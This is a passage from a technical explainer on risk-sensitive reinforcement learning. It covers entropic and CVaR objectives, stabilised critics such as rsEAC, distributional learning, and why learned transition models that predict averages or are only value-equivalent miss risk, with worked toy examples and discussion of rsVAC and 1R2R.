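In the tests, an agent trades a stock for ten steps while its price moves at random. In the simplest version, the price doesn't affect what the agent can earn later, so its movements act like reward noise, and all three losses were about equally accurate. A second version adds a final payment that depends on the square of the price change, so random transitions matter. The softplus loss then learned the wrong value, as the theory predicts. In a third test, the agent has to offset the risk of an option it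 has sold. All five runs with squared error on Z failed at β = −10, while the other two losses converged.

The first two versions have exact solutions, so the tests can check the learned values as well as the agent's behavior. But the agent's trades don't affect the price, so these tests can't show whether an agent learns to avoid risky states.

### rsEAC

Granados and Pacheco's rsEAC keeps the squared error on Z but never computes Z directly. It has two networks, a critic that estimates values and an actor that chooses actions. The critic learns as follows:

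1. It outputs x, an estimate of log Z(s,a), so that x/β is the entropic value. The target is also a logarithm, y = βr + x′, where x′ is the estimate for the next state and action.
2. The gradient of the squared error contains the factor eˣ(eˣ − eʸ). The method rewrites this as eᵐ × f, where m = x + max(x, y) and f always lies between −1 and 1. Only eᵐ can now overflow or vanish.
3. It subtracts the same constant from every m in a training batch: the largest m if β is positive and the smallest if β is negative. This rescales the whole batch without changing the relative weights.
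4. It clips what remains of each exponent to between −c and c. In the robot tests c was 5, so one sample's factor eᵐ could be at most e⁵, or about 148, times another's.

With these changes, the agent learned an optimal policy on CartPole at all four values of β.

However, clipping changes the relative weights, which can bring back the one-sample trap. In the 0-or-10 example at β = −1, if the batch also contains a sample from the state worth 10, for which m is −20, both outcomes of the uncertain action reach the upper limit and get the same factor. The updates then balance at x = −5, giving a value of 5 instead of 0.69.

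By the same formulas, clipping has no effect if the values in a batch differ by less than about 2.5/|β|. This threshold is 50 to 1,000 units for the risk-averse settings in the robot tests, but only 2.5 units at β = −1. The robots still learned to avoid noisy rewards, so clipping left enough of the correction in those tests to affect their behavior.

The actor needs a gradient too. Earlier methods weighted whole episodes by exp(βG), which lets a few episodes dominate. Granados and Pacheco derive a gradient that uses the critic instead. For a policy μ that always picks the same action in a given state, it contains no exponential of the values:

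$$\nabla_\theta J=\int\rho^*(s)\,\nabla_\theta\mu(s)\,\nabla_aQ(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)}\,ds$$

The actor changes each action in the direction that raises the critic's value. The weights ρ* describe how often the policy would visit each state under tilted transitions, which make bad luck more common when β is negative. In practice, rsEAC uses the states stored in its memory, so it doesn't give unlucky states this extra weight. Granados and Pacheco prove only for policies stored as a table that small updates of this kind never make the policy worse.

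### The cliff experiment

Their one test with random transitions is the grid with a cliff and random slips, where the penalty is 1 for a step and 10 for a fall. The agents trained for 50,000 episodes, took random actions 10% of the time and used a discount factor of 0.85. The agent with β = −1 kept away from the cliff, the one with β = 1 walked along its edge, and the one with β = 0.1 behaved like a risk-neutral agent.

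At β = −10, the learned values exploded and the agent couldn't reach the goal. Each step multiplies Z by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and a fall contributes a factor of e¹⁰⁰, so numerical problems are unsurprising. The discount factor may also have contributed. The total discounted penalty for walking forever is at most 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7, which is less than the penalty for a fall. If every route to the goal carries some risk of falling, an agent this cautious could prefer never to reach it, even if the arithmetic were exact.

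The evidence is also limited to one sampled path for each β, without rates of falling or average returns. The agents learned Z in a table rather than with rsEAC's stabilised critic, which Granados and Pacheco tested only without transition noise.

The comparison with R-AC, an earlier exponential method that trains its critic on Z directly, has the same gap. On an inverted pendulum with noisy rewards, rsEAC learned to seek the noise at β = 1 and avoid it at β = −1, with high returns, while R-AC had low returns and showed no clear attitude to risk. Together with rsEAC's lead over R-AC on the larger robots, this is good evidence that stabilising the critic matters.

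Granados and Pacheco list three limitations: the exponential may still cause instability in some tasks, users have to tune β for each task, and the method has no regret guarantee.

### How much data exponential learning needs

Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, prove such a guarantee on estimation error for tasks that never end. Their objective is the entropic value of the total reward divided by the number of steps. (They work with costs, so their positive risk parameter is the risk-averse one.)

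Only the ratios between Z values affect which action is best, so the algorithm can rescale them all by the same factor. In each round, it freezes its current estimates and divides them by the largest state value to keep them from growing without limit. It then uses a single stream of experience to estimate the right-hand side of the exponential Bellman equation, and the next round starts from this estimate.

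Mirza and colleagues show that reaching an expected error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the task. Halving the error therefore takes roughly four times as much data, as it does when estimating an ordinary average. They describe this as the first finite-time guarantee for model-free learning in this setting.

The constants can be enormous, though, because they grow exponentially with the product of |β|, the range of costs and J, the number of rounds before an error in the estimates is certain to shrink. For Q-learning, the worst-case bound on J grows exponentially with the number of states. The result shows how error falls as the amount of data grows, but it doesn't give a practical number of samples for a large task.

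Sassone and Pang (2026), in *Two-timescale variational Q-learning for ergodic risk-sensitive control of Markov chains*, study the same type of task and try to make early learning more stable. They point out that an existing algorithm multiplies by the exponential of the cost and divides by one of its own estimates, and that both steps can magnify errors. Their algorithm instead updates the values by addition. It uses the identity from control as inference that rewrites a log-expectation as a trade-off between high values and divergence from the real transitions, and it learns the tilted transition probabilities alongside the values.

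Sassone and Pang prove that their algorithm converges. On a queue with random arrivals and service times, its errors were smaller and less variable than those of the existing algorithm, especially in short runs. However, it also estimates the transition probabilities as it runs, and they acknowledge that it could be called model-based.

### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full distribution of returns for each state and action instead of a single value. Let F be the cumulative distribution, the probability that the return is at most z. For a fixed reward r, the distributional Bellman equation then becomes

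$$F_{s,a}(z)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,F_{s'}\!\Big(\frac{z-r}{\gamma}\Big)$$

The agent shifts and scales the distribution from each next state, then mixes these distributions in proportion to the transition probabilities. Each sampled next state supplies one component, and the components average to the correct mixture over many samples. Like learning Z, this avoids the one-sample trap because the agent averages before it applies the risk measure.

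In the 0-or-10 example, half the targets put all their probability on 0 and the other half put it all on 10, so the learned distribution gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. This distribution has a mean of 5, a CVaR of 0 over the worst half, and an entropic value of 0.69 at β = −1. A critic trained on Z gives only the entropic value. Computing a different measure for the same policy takes no extra training, but a different measure may call for a different policy, which would require more training.

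The training loss has to preserve the mixture. Squared error between cumulative distributions does this because the average of the targets minimises it. Without the square, the minimum can move to the more common outcome, so a 75–25 mixture would lose its rarer part. The loss in Théate and Ernst's paper takes the square root of each sample's total squared error, which would have this effect if implemented as written, but their learned distributions do show separate peaks for good and bad outcomes.

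A third toy world combines the reward noise and transition noise that the other two separate. On a 3-by-3 grid, the shortest path leads through a trap that subtracts about 2 from the reward a quarter of the time. The agent can go around the trap on either side, but wind pushes the agent one square to the left in 25% of moves. The risk-neutral agent averaged 0.35, with a 10th percentile of −1.03, while the risk-sensitive agent averaged 0.33, with a 10th percentile of 0.02.

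Much of this improvement probably comes from avoiding the trap, whose reward is random. The "risky transitions" world, which has wind but no trap, is better evidence about random transitions. Both worlds have only nine squares, and Théate and Ernst do not prove that their method converges.

Even with accurate distributions, the agent also needs a rule for using them to choose actions. If it takes the action with the highest CVaR in every state, it runs into the time inconsistency of static CVaR.

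For nested measures, an agent can learn from single samples without estimating the whole distribution. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) presents a method that learns a quantile and a CVaR value together, at different speeds. Once the quantile is known, CVaR is an ordinary average of shortfalls, so a single sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate.

All these methods still need data on rare transitions. A next state with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 visits, in which case the learned distribution doesn't include its effect. The representation also has to cover the full range of returns. Théate and Ernst limit theirs to returns between −2 and 2, which is enough for their small grids but would cut off a larger loss.

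How accurately the network must learn the tail of the return distribution depends on the risk measure. Suppose the return is always 0, but the network wrongly assigns a probability of 0.1% to a return of −20. The mean falls to −0.02, CVaR over the worst 10% falls to −0.2, and the entropic value at β = −1 falls to −13.1.

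## What a learned transition model must preserve

An agent that first learns a transition model can draw any number of next states from the same state and action. This avoids the problem of having only one sample, but only if the model produces the possible next states in roughly the right proportions. Many learned models can't do this because they predict a single next state.

### Predicting the average outcome

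Suppose a car on an icy road slides 2 meters left or 2 meters right with equal probability. The ditch on the left costs 10, the snowbank on the right costs 2, and the middle of the road costs nothing. A network trained on squared error learns the position ŷ that minimises

$$\tfrac12(-2-\hat y)^2+\tfrac12(2-\hat y)^2=4+\hat y^2$$

The minimum is at ŷ = 0, so the network predicts that the car stays in the middle of the road, which never happens. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (Porcher, Carion et al., 2026) gives the general result that squared error always leads to the average outcome. Absolute error is no better here, because every position from −2 to 2 has the same error. If the left becomes slightly more likely, the best prediction is −2, which leaves out the right-hand outcome.

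A planner that uses this prediction values the icy road at 0. The true mean is −6, and the entropic value at β = −0.5 is −8.7. If a detour has a value of −4, even a risk-neutral planner wrongly chooses the icy road.

A model that predicts a single next state sometimes gets the mean return right but misstates the risk. For the bridge that leaves a trip of either 2 or 12 units, a model that predicts a trip of 7 gives the correct mean, but its entropic value at β = −0.5 is −7, when the true value is −10.6. With one predicted next state and fixed rewards, the entropic value no longer depends on β, as in the one-sample trap, and CVaR no longer depends on α, so the planner makes the same choices however cautious its designer wants it to be.

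Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2017, when Song, Grimm and colleagues trained a single-prediction network on small grid worlds with random moves (*Learning Approximate Stochastic Transition Models*). The network smeared the agent across the neighboring squares in proportion to their probabilities, and none of its predictions was a valid state. Single-prediction models are still common, partly because they are simple. The survey *World Models* (2026) warns that they may blur uncertain futures, and Porcher and colleagues note that most models that predict the features of future video frames are still deterministic.

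### Correct values without the risk

A model can also leave out information about risk by design. Learning everything about a complicated environment takes a lot of data and a large model, so some methods learn only what affects decisions. A model is value-equivalent (strictly, "proper value equivalent") if it correctly predicts every policy's expected return from every state. Christopher Grimm and colleagues proved in 2021 that this is enough for risk-neutral planning, because a policy that is best in the model is also best in the real environment.

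Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, show that it isn't enough for risk. Their example has one state, two actions and a discount factor of ½. Action a always pays 0. Action b pays +1 or −1 with equal chance at every step, so the return from always choosing b is

$$\pm1\pm\tfrac12\pm\tfrac14\pm\cdots$$

The signs work like the binary digits of a random number, so the return is uniform between −2 and 2. A model in which b always gives a reward of 0 is value-equivalent to the true environment, since every policy has a mean return of 0 in both.

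| Always choosing b | True environment | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 1.33 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst half | −1 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −1.8 | 0 |
| Entropic value, β = −1 | −0.60 | 0 |

A risk-averse agent should always choose a, but the two actions are tied in the model. If b's reward were 0.01 higher per step, b would rank first in the model under all these measures, although its true CVaR over the worst half would still be −0.98.

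Kastner and colleagues prove that value equivalence guarantees optimal planning only for objectives that are increasing functions of the mean. If a risk measure ranks one of two gambles with the same mean above the other, one can build a one-step task with those gambles as its two actions. A model that replaces each gamble with its mean is value-equivalent, but a planner using it can't tell which action is better. Some value-equivalent models, including the true environment, still preserve risk.

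The randomness in these examples is reward noise. Value equivalence can constrain transitions more tightly because it must hold for every policy. In the key game, suppose a policy picks the matching key with probability p in the left room and q in the right room, and never takes the safe payment. Its mean return is 5p + 5q. A model can match this for every p and q only if it sends the agent to each room half the time, so it must keep the coin flip. For the closed bridge, where the driver has no later choices, a model with a fixed trip of 7 units is value-equivalent but omits the risk.

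### How large the loss can be

Kastner and colleagues also give a lower bound on the loss for spectral risk measures. These are weighted averages of the quantiles of the return, with weights that never increase from the worst outcomes to the best. The mean gives every quantile a weight of 1, while CVaR gives a weight of 1/α to the worst fraction α and zero to the rest. Suppose a measure gives the best fraction ε of outcomes a weight of at most δ. Then there is a task with a value-equivalent model in which planning can lose at least

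$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon\,(1-\delta)$$

where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. (The paper prints ε(1 − δ(1 − ε)), which would imply a loss even for the mean, where δ = 1 and value equivalence is sufficient. The version here corrects a step in the proof and gives the same result for CVaR.)

For CVaR, ε is 1 − α and δ is 0, so the bound grows as the agent becomes more cautious. At α = 0.1 in the two-action example, the bound is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, which is what the agent loses by choosing b. This is a worst case, since the proof uses a task built for the purpose and assumes that the planner breaks the tie in favor of the worse action.

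### Matching distributions or chosen statistics

One remedy is distribution equivalence, which requires the model to give every policy its correct distribution of returns from every state. Every policy then has the same score under any static risk measure in the model as in reality, so the best policy is also the same.

This guarantee covers only policies that choose actions based only on the current state, while optimizing static CVaR may also require knowing the reward so far. The guarantee also doesn't extend to nested risk, which depends on both the distribution of returns and when the agent learns the random outcomes.

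Matching whole distributions is also intractable in practice, because no finite set of numbers can describe every distribution. Kastner and colleagues therefore propose matching only chosen statistics, such as the first two moments of the return, E[G] and E[G²]. The model is then safe for any risk measure computable from those statistics. Two moments are enough for mean-variance but not for CVaR. An even gamble between −1.15 and 1.15 has nearly the same mean and variance as b's uniform return, but its CVaR over the worst 10% is −1.15 instead of −1.8.

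The training loss builds on Bellman equations for the statistics. For a given policy, the two moments M₁ and M₂ satisfy

$$M_1(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma M_1(s')\big],\qquad M_2(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r^2+2\gamma\,r\,M_1(s')+\gamma^2M_2(s')\big]$$

To score a model, one starts with the true moments, applies these equations k times using the model's rewards and transitions, and measures how far the results move:

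$$L(\tilde m)=\sum_{\pi}\big\|M^{\pi}-(T^{\pi}_{\tilde m})^{k}M^{\pi}\big\|^2$$

M^π contains the true moments in every state under policy π, and T applies the equations in the model m̃ once. An equivalent model leaves these moments unchanged. For action b, the true first and second moments are 0 and 4/3. In the model where b always gives a reward of 0, one update leaves the first moment at 0 but changes the second to ¼ × 4/3 = 1/3. The loss is (4/3 − 1/3)² = 1, while a loss based only on means would be zero.

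For large tasks, where the true statistics are unknown, Kastner and colleagues use the statistics ŝ that a model-free agent is learning. The loss compares ŝ at the observed next state x′ with ŝ at a next state x̃′ drawn from the model. This version has a weakness when transitions are random. For a given state and action, the two draws are independent, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat s(x')-\hat s(\tilde x'))^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}\,\hat s(x')+\mathrm{Var}\,\hat s(\tilde x')+\big(\mathbb{E}\,\hat s(x')-\mathbb{E}\,\hat s(\tilde x')\big)^2$$

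The middle term penalises the model for producing varied next states, which pushes it back towards a single prediction. This may do no harm if the statistics are moments, because each moment of a random outcome is the average of that moment over the possible next states. Quantiles don't average this way. For example, if the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal chance, averaging the quantiles gives a value of 5 with certainty.

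### What the experiments found

Kastner and colleagues ran small-scale tests in three grid worlds with random slips: four rooms, a frozen lake and a windy cliff. For each world, they learned a value-equivalent model, a two-moment model and an ordinary model fitted by maximum likelihood. They then planned for CVaR over the worst half of outcomes in each model and tested the policies in the real task. Across 20 repetitions, the two-moment model led to better policies than the value-equivalent model in all three worlds. These results are more relevant evidence than the one-state example because all three worlds have transition noise, but two moments don't guarantee good planning for CVaR.

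In the larger test, agents decided when to exercise a stock option. They trained on simulated prices and were scored on real prices of ten large US stocks from 2016 to 2019. After 10,000 interactions, adding a statistic-matching model to an existing quantile-based method improved CVaR at all levels below about 0.8. A value-equivalent model did poorly at low levels, as the theory predicts. Prices move in small steps, so the possible next states are close together. The weakness in the loss therefore probably mattered little.

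The advantage over maximum likelihood grew when the state contained more irrelevant variables. A model trained by maximum likelihood uses part of its limited capacity to predict those variables. With enough flexibility and data to learn the full transition probabilities, it would work for any risk measure. Kastner and colleagues leave open how well a set of statistics works for risk measures it doesn't cover, and how much is lost by training on a random sample of policies.

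### When next states fall into separate groups

Models most often represent random next states with a Gaussian, predicting its mean and variance. A Gaussian fitted to the sliding car has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 meters. It therefore gives a 38% chance that the car ends up within 1 meter of the center and a 13% chance that it slides more than 3 meters, though neither ever happens.

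A mixture model instead predicts several Gaussians, each with its own probability. *MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) compared this with a single Gaussian on outcomes that fall into two groups. The two models were equally accurate when the groups overlapped almost completely. When the groups were far apart, the single Gaussian's energy distance from the true distribution (which is zero when two distributions match) was about 87 times the mixture's, even though the networks had almost the same number of parameters.

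Huang also tested planning with a simulated robot that may pass on either side of an obstacle at random. The table lists results for several planners. The first three use the same mixture model, and the last uses the true simulator.

| Planner | Collisions | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture, average path only | 55.6% | 1.20 |
| Mixture, average cost over samples | 0.25% | 1.16 |
| Mixture, CVaR | 0.16% | 1.17 |
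| Single Gaussian | 0.00% | 1.45 |
| Separate paths with no spread around them | 6.0% | 1.16 |
| True simulator, average cost | 0.18% | 1.16 |

The first two rows show that a good model doesn't help if the planner averages its predictions before computing the cost, because the average path can miss the obstacle while one of the two real paths hits it. The Gaussian put probability between the two paths, where the obstacle was, so the robot was too cautious and took a 25% longer route. A Gaussian's errors won't always be on the cautious side, though. On the icy road, it would lead to too little caution because the space between the outcomes is safe.

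*Interpretable Dynamics Models for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Kaiser, Otte and colleagues, 2019) gives an older example, in which a canoeist earns more reward closer to a waterfall but returns to the start after going over it. A standard model with Gaussian noise couldn't represent these dynamics well enough to find a good policy. A model with one mode for staying in the river and another for falling found good policies from about 250 observations, compared with about 2,500 for a model-free method. However, the designers helped this model by specifying that there were two modes.

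Generative networks can be trained without choosing the number of groups. They turn random numbers into next states, so they learn a version of the rule s′ = h(s, a, ξ). In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces candidates and another is trained to distinguish them from real data. GANs can omit whole groups of outcomes. Song and colleagues filmed a marble that rolls up or down at random when it meets a pillar. In 30 sequences generated by a standard GAN, the marble rolled up in 80% and down in none, and the rest were invalid. Their modified GAN produced both directions, 43% up and 34% down, but 23% of its sequences were invalid. If rolling down were dangerous, a risk-averse planner using the standard GAN would not account for that risk.

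Porcher and colleagues use flow matching, a newer method that gradually transforms noise into a possible future. They tested it on shapes that bounce or reverse at random when they hit a wall. The average distance from a real future to the nearest prediction was 4.3, compared with 18.8 for a deterministic network with the same architecture.

This measure doesn't account for how often each future occurs, so a model that gives a 1% outcome a probability of 50% could still score well. But risk estimates depend heavily on these probabilities. The branch probabilities in Huang's navigation model were off by 1.6 percentage points on average, which is a small error for two common routes but would be larger than the whole probability of a 1% disaster. If that disaster has a return of −100 and all other outcomes return 0, CVaR over the worst 10% is −10. A model that overestimates the disaster's probability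 by 1.6 points, as 2.6%, would give −26.

### Long simulated runs

Small errors in a single step can become large over an episode. If the true chance of an accident is 1% per step and the model's is 0.5%, the chance of at least one accident in 100 steps is 63% in reality and 39% in the model. The chance of having produced an invalid state also grows with each step. In one of the grid worlds that Song and colleagues used, 92% of the next states the modified GAN generated were valid. At that rate, only 43% of ten-step runs would be valid throughout.

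Another problem with predicting averages is that the model must make its next prediction from a state that never occurs in the data. Porcher and colleagues found that the deterministic network's error grew faster over time than their own model's. But they scored their model on the closest of three samples, which favors any model that produces varied predictions.

A model's predictions can also be right at each step but form a wrong sequence. Huang trained a model on an object that turns up, turns down or goes straight. The model learned all three possibilities at each future frame but sampled each frame separately, and 99.6% of its sequences switched between directions at least once. Sampling one direction for the whole sequence removed the switching.

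This error matters for risk because it removes the correlations between steps. For example, when a single coin flip fixes ten payments, a model that draws each payment separately makes them independent and so greatly underestimates the risk. A model that simulates one step at a time avoids this if its state records which road the agent is on.

One way to check a learned transition model is to compare a direct prediction several steps ahead with the result of repeated one-step predictions. Huang added a training penalty for disagreement between the two, which reduced the disagreement by about 22% in the navigation task. But the direct predictions' energy distance from the true distribution rose from 0.003 to 0.012. Agreement between the two predictions is therefore not evidence that either is accurate.

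### Planning without sampling

Even with a good model, averaging over sampled next states adds noise to the planner's targets. Sharma and Precup (2026), in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*, compute the average exactly by choosing a form for the value function whose average depends only on the mean and covariance that the model predicts.

Their value function is a sum of bell-shaped bumps. In one dimension, a bump with height w, center c and sharpness λ is w exp(−λ(s − c)²/2). If the next state is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the bump's average is

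$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{1+\lambda\sigma^2}}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lambda(\mu-c)^2}{2(1+\lambda\sigma^2)}\Big)$$

Finding the best next action could make this average intractable. Sharma and Precup avoid this by making the action value a quadratic function of the action that peaks at the best action. The value at the peak is V(s′), so the planner only has to average V.

Suppose the value of a position on a road is a bump of height 10 centered at 0, with λ = 1, and the model predicts a position with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The formula gives an expected value of 4.5, while a planner that uses only the predicted mean gets 10. Averaging 4 samples gives the right answer on average, but with a typical error of about 1.8. With 16 samples, the error is still about 0.9.

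If the car always slides 2 meters left or right, the true average is 1.4, so the exact calculation for the Gaussian is still far off. The formula also works for a mixture of Gaussians if one applies it to each component and weights the results by the components' probabilities. Two narrow components at −2 and 2 would give about 1.4.

On two small control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a pendulum, the method learned better policies than a mean-only version and two model-free methods. On the pendulum, it also beat versions that used 4 or 16 samples. But the physics in both tasks was deterministic. Sharma and Precup added Gaussian noise to the agent's observations, which looks like transition noise to the agent and matches the form their model assumes. The tests therefore don't show how the method handles outcomes that fall into separate groups. The number of bumps it needs also grows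 quickly with the number of state variables.

The method maximises the average return, so it doesn't make an agent risk-averse. Sharma and Precup don't test whether it extends to the entropic value, but it might, because the Bellman equation for Z = exp(βQ) needs only an ordinary average over next states. If rewards were fixed and the agent represented the exponential value of each state as a sum of bumps, the same formula would give that average exactly.

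## Training a cautious policy inside a learned model

A designer with a learned transition model can make an agent cautious without changing how the agent learns. The designer alters the model so that bad next states occur more often than the learned model predicts, simulates experience from the altered model, and trains an ordinary agent to maximise its average return on that experience.

The bridge is closed half the time, so a trip takes either 2 or 12 units and averages 7. If the simulation closes it 71% of the time, the simulated average rises to 9.1, and an agent trained there would prefer another road that always takes 8. The agent never computes a risk measure, but it acts like a driver who scores roads by CVaR over the worst 70% of trips, because the worst 70% of real bridge trips also average about 9.1 units.

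*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) describes the same principle in general terms. An agent becomes risk-seeking if something in its training environment anticipates its plans and helps them succeed, while biasing a model towards bad outcomes makes the agent risk-averse.

The risk measure determines how far to distort the model's probabilities. For CVaR, the distorted model can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α, and the CVaR is the lowest mean return within that limit. The entropic value has no such limit, but it penalizes every departure from the real probabilities.

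### What it costs to bend the model

The method rsVAC (risk-sensitive variational actor-critic), from Granados and colleagues, bends the model for the entropic value. (The values of β below are converted from their reciprocal parameter.)

Let p be the real distribution of episodes under some policy, and q the distribution under a bent model. An average over p can be rewritten as a weighted average over q. Since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

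$$\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\beta G}\big]=\log\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\frac{p}{q}\,e^{\beta G}\Big]\;\ge\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[G]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Dividing by a negative β reverses the inequality:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\beta G}\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_q[G]+\frac{1}{|\beta|}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Changing the model's probabilities can lower the mean return, but the KL term adds a penalty for moving away from the real probabilities. The two sides differ by KL(q‖p̃)/|β|, where p̃ is the tilted distribution, proportional to p × exp(βG). This difference is zero when q equals p̃, so the best way to change the model is to tilt it with negative β.

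For the bridge at β = −0.5, tilting raises the chance of a closure from 50% to 99.3% and lowers the mean to −11.9. Adding the penalty for tilting, 1.3, gives the bridge's entropic value of −10.6.

The charge splits into one term per step, so an ordinary agent can maximise the right-hand side if it trains in the bent model on corrected rewards:

$$\hat r=r+\frac{1}{|\beta|}\Big(\log\frac{q(s'\mid s,a)}{p(s'\mid s,a)}+\log\frac{q(r\mid s,a)}{p(r\mid s,a)}\Big)$$

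In the bridge example, the correction adds 1.4 if the bridge is closed and subtracts 8.6 if it is open. Both outcomes are then worth −10.6, so a single simulated trip gives the correct entropic value. This avoids the one-sample trap, provided the bent model matches the tilted one exactly.

The bound isn't always tight, because rsVAC distorts the distributions of the reward and the next state separately and doesn't distort the policy's distribution over actions. It is tight if the policy always picks the same action in a given state and the reward noise is independent of the next state. The can-collecting robot's penalty would violate the independence condition.

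### How rsVAC learns

1. Act in the real environment and store every transition.
2. Fit two networks to the stored data, one that predicts a Gaussian distribution for the reward and one that does the same for the next state.
3. Train a bent copy of each network. With negative β, training pushes the copies towards low rewards and low-value next states, minus the charge for departing from the fitted networks. Each sample is a mean plus a standard deviation times random noise, so gradients can pass from the critic's value estimates back into the copies.
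4. Start from stored states, let the current policy act, and draw rewards and next states from the bent copies.
5. Train a standard actor-critic method on these samples with the corrected rewards, then repeat.

In the experiments the simulated runs were only one step long, so model errors had no chance to build up within a run.

When β is positive, bending the model and improving the policy both raise the same objective, so alternating between them makes steady progress. When β is negative, bending the model lowers the objective, while improving the policy raises it. Granados and colleagues acknowledge that the cautious version is therefore not guaranteed to improve in every round.

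VMBPO, an earlier method published by Yinlam Chow and colleagues in 2021, also learns a distorted transition model. According to Granados and colleagues, it covers only positive β and fixed rewards. Its model makes favourable transitions more likely than they really are, as exact inference does in the control-as-inference framework, so no setting produces a cautious agent. Shrinking β towards zero only makes the agent risk-neutral.

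rsVAC can also adjust β automatically. The designer sets a budget for the divergence between the bent and fitted models at each transition, and training moves β until the bent model uses up the budget. In a small grid world, β converged to the same value from different starting points. The designer still has to choose the budget, though. If a budget of ε applied to the whole episode, the resulting score would be EVaR at α = exp(−ε), so a budget of 2.3 would correspond to α = 10%. A per-transition budget has no such simple meaning.

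In the tests with neural networks, Granados and colleagues left out the logarithmic corrections to the reward. They found that the corrections made the critic unstable and had no effect on its risk sensitivity. But leaving them out changes how much caution a given β produces. Tilting a Gaussian reward with variance σ² lowers its mean by |β|σ², and the correction adds back half of that. Without the correction, the penalty is twice as large as it should be. At β = −0.5, a road with mean reward −10 and variance 8 should count as −12, but it would count as −14 and rank below a road with a certain reward of −13.

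They also found that it helped to distort the transition model using a separate critic trained only on real data, which keeps the distorted model from making its own value estimates ever more pessimistic. That critic estimates average returns, so it doesn't distinguish a safe next state from a risky one with the same mean. With both changes, β is better understood as a way to adjust caution than as an exact trade-off between risk and return.

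### A cliff and a noisy square

Two of the tests have random transitions, while the robot tests put the noise in the rewards. One of the two is a grid world with a cliff, where the agent sometimes moves in a random direction. A fall brings a large penalty and sends the agent back to the start. The grid is small enough for exact tables, so it tests the objective without error from neural networks.

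Granados and colleagues sampled 1,000 episodes for each policy. With β = 1, the agent took the shortest path and occasionally fell. With β = −2, it avoided the cliff region entirely and took longer. Ordinary Q-learning was in between and rarely fell. In a separate comparison of average returns, rsVAC with positive β did about as well as Q-learning and VMBPO. That comparison left out negative β, so it doesn't show how much average return the cautious agent gives up.

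The other test takes place in a square 14 units wide. The agent starts in the middle and moves one unit per step in any direction, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate. If it leaves through the bottom edge, it earns more the closer it is to a corner, up to 100. If it leaves through a side, it loses 100.

With β = −0.5, most episodes ended less than 2.8 units from the middle line of the square. With β = 0.5, most ended within 1.4 units of a side wall. A nearly risk-neutral agent with β = 0.01 mostly ended between these regions. Plots of the learned models show that for negative β, the simulated noise pushes the agent towards the side walls, so the agent learns to stay away from them.

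This is rsVAC's most relevant result for transition noise because it combines random transitions with learned networks. It is also a favorable case, since the real noise and the model are both Gaussian. The results include the regions where episodes ended but no CVaR or entropic values. They therefore show that β changes behavior in the right direction, but not that the amount of caution is right.

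### Keeping the worst of ten

An agent that learns from a fixed log has another problem. It can find actions for which the model wrongly predicts a high return, simply because the log contains few examples of them. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, address this problem and random transitions with a single mechanism. Their method, 1R2R, works as follows:

1. Train seven networks on the log and keep the five with the smallest errors on held-out data. Each predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward.
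2. Start from a logged state and let the current policy choose an action.
3. Draw ten candidate next states, picking a network at random for each one.
4. Rank the candidates by the critic's values, keep the worst share α, and choose one of those at random.
5. Add the result to the simulated data and continue from there for one or five steps in all.
6. Train soft actor-critic on batches that are half logged and half simulated.

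Suppose the ten candidates have values of 1, 3, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13, and α = 0.2. The method keeps the states worth 1 and 3 and picks each with probability ½. The action's average value then appears to be 2, although the mean of all ten is 8. Rigter and colleagues used milder settings of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which would give 5, 6.3 and 7.4 here.

Ten samples can be enough for rare disasters because the method only has to make them more common by the right factor. At α = 0.2, if the worst next state has a probability of 1%, CVaR requires it to make up 5% of the simulated data. A batch of ten contains that state about 10% of the time, and the method then usually picks it with probability ½, which gives the required 5%. For common outcomes, the small batch makes the penalty slightly too mild. If values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the two lowest of ten average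 1.27σ below the mean, while the true CVaR is 1.40σ below it.

### Why chance and ignorance raise the same penalty

Networks trained on the same log tend to make predictions that differ more where data are scarce. The size of this difference is therefore a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty, while the noise that each network predicts represents aleatoric uncertainty.

Rigter and colleagues work out a simple case in which each network predicts a Gaussian with standard deviation σ_A, and the networks' means vary with standard deviation σ_E. Drawing a network at random and then a next state from it gives a total variance of σ_A² + σ_E², by the law of total variance. If the value changes by K for each unit of change in the next state, then

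$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=V(\mu_0)-|K|\,\frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{\alpha}\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

Here μ₀ is the average predicted next state, z_α is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution, and φ is its density. The fraction is 1.40 at α = 0.2. Keeping only the worst candidates therefore penalises both risky and unfamiliar actions.

In a one-step example, the agent picks a number as its action, and its reward is the resulting next state. An ordinary planner chooses 1, which is outside the logged data, because the networks extrapolate a high reward there. Within the data, 0.4 has the highest mean reward, but its rewards vary widely. A planner that uses CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes chooses −0.35, which has a lower mean but is in the data and gives more consistent rewards.

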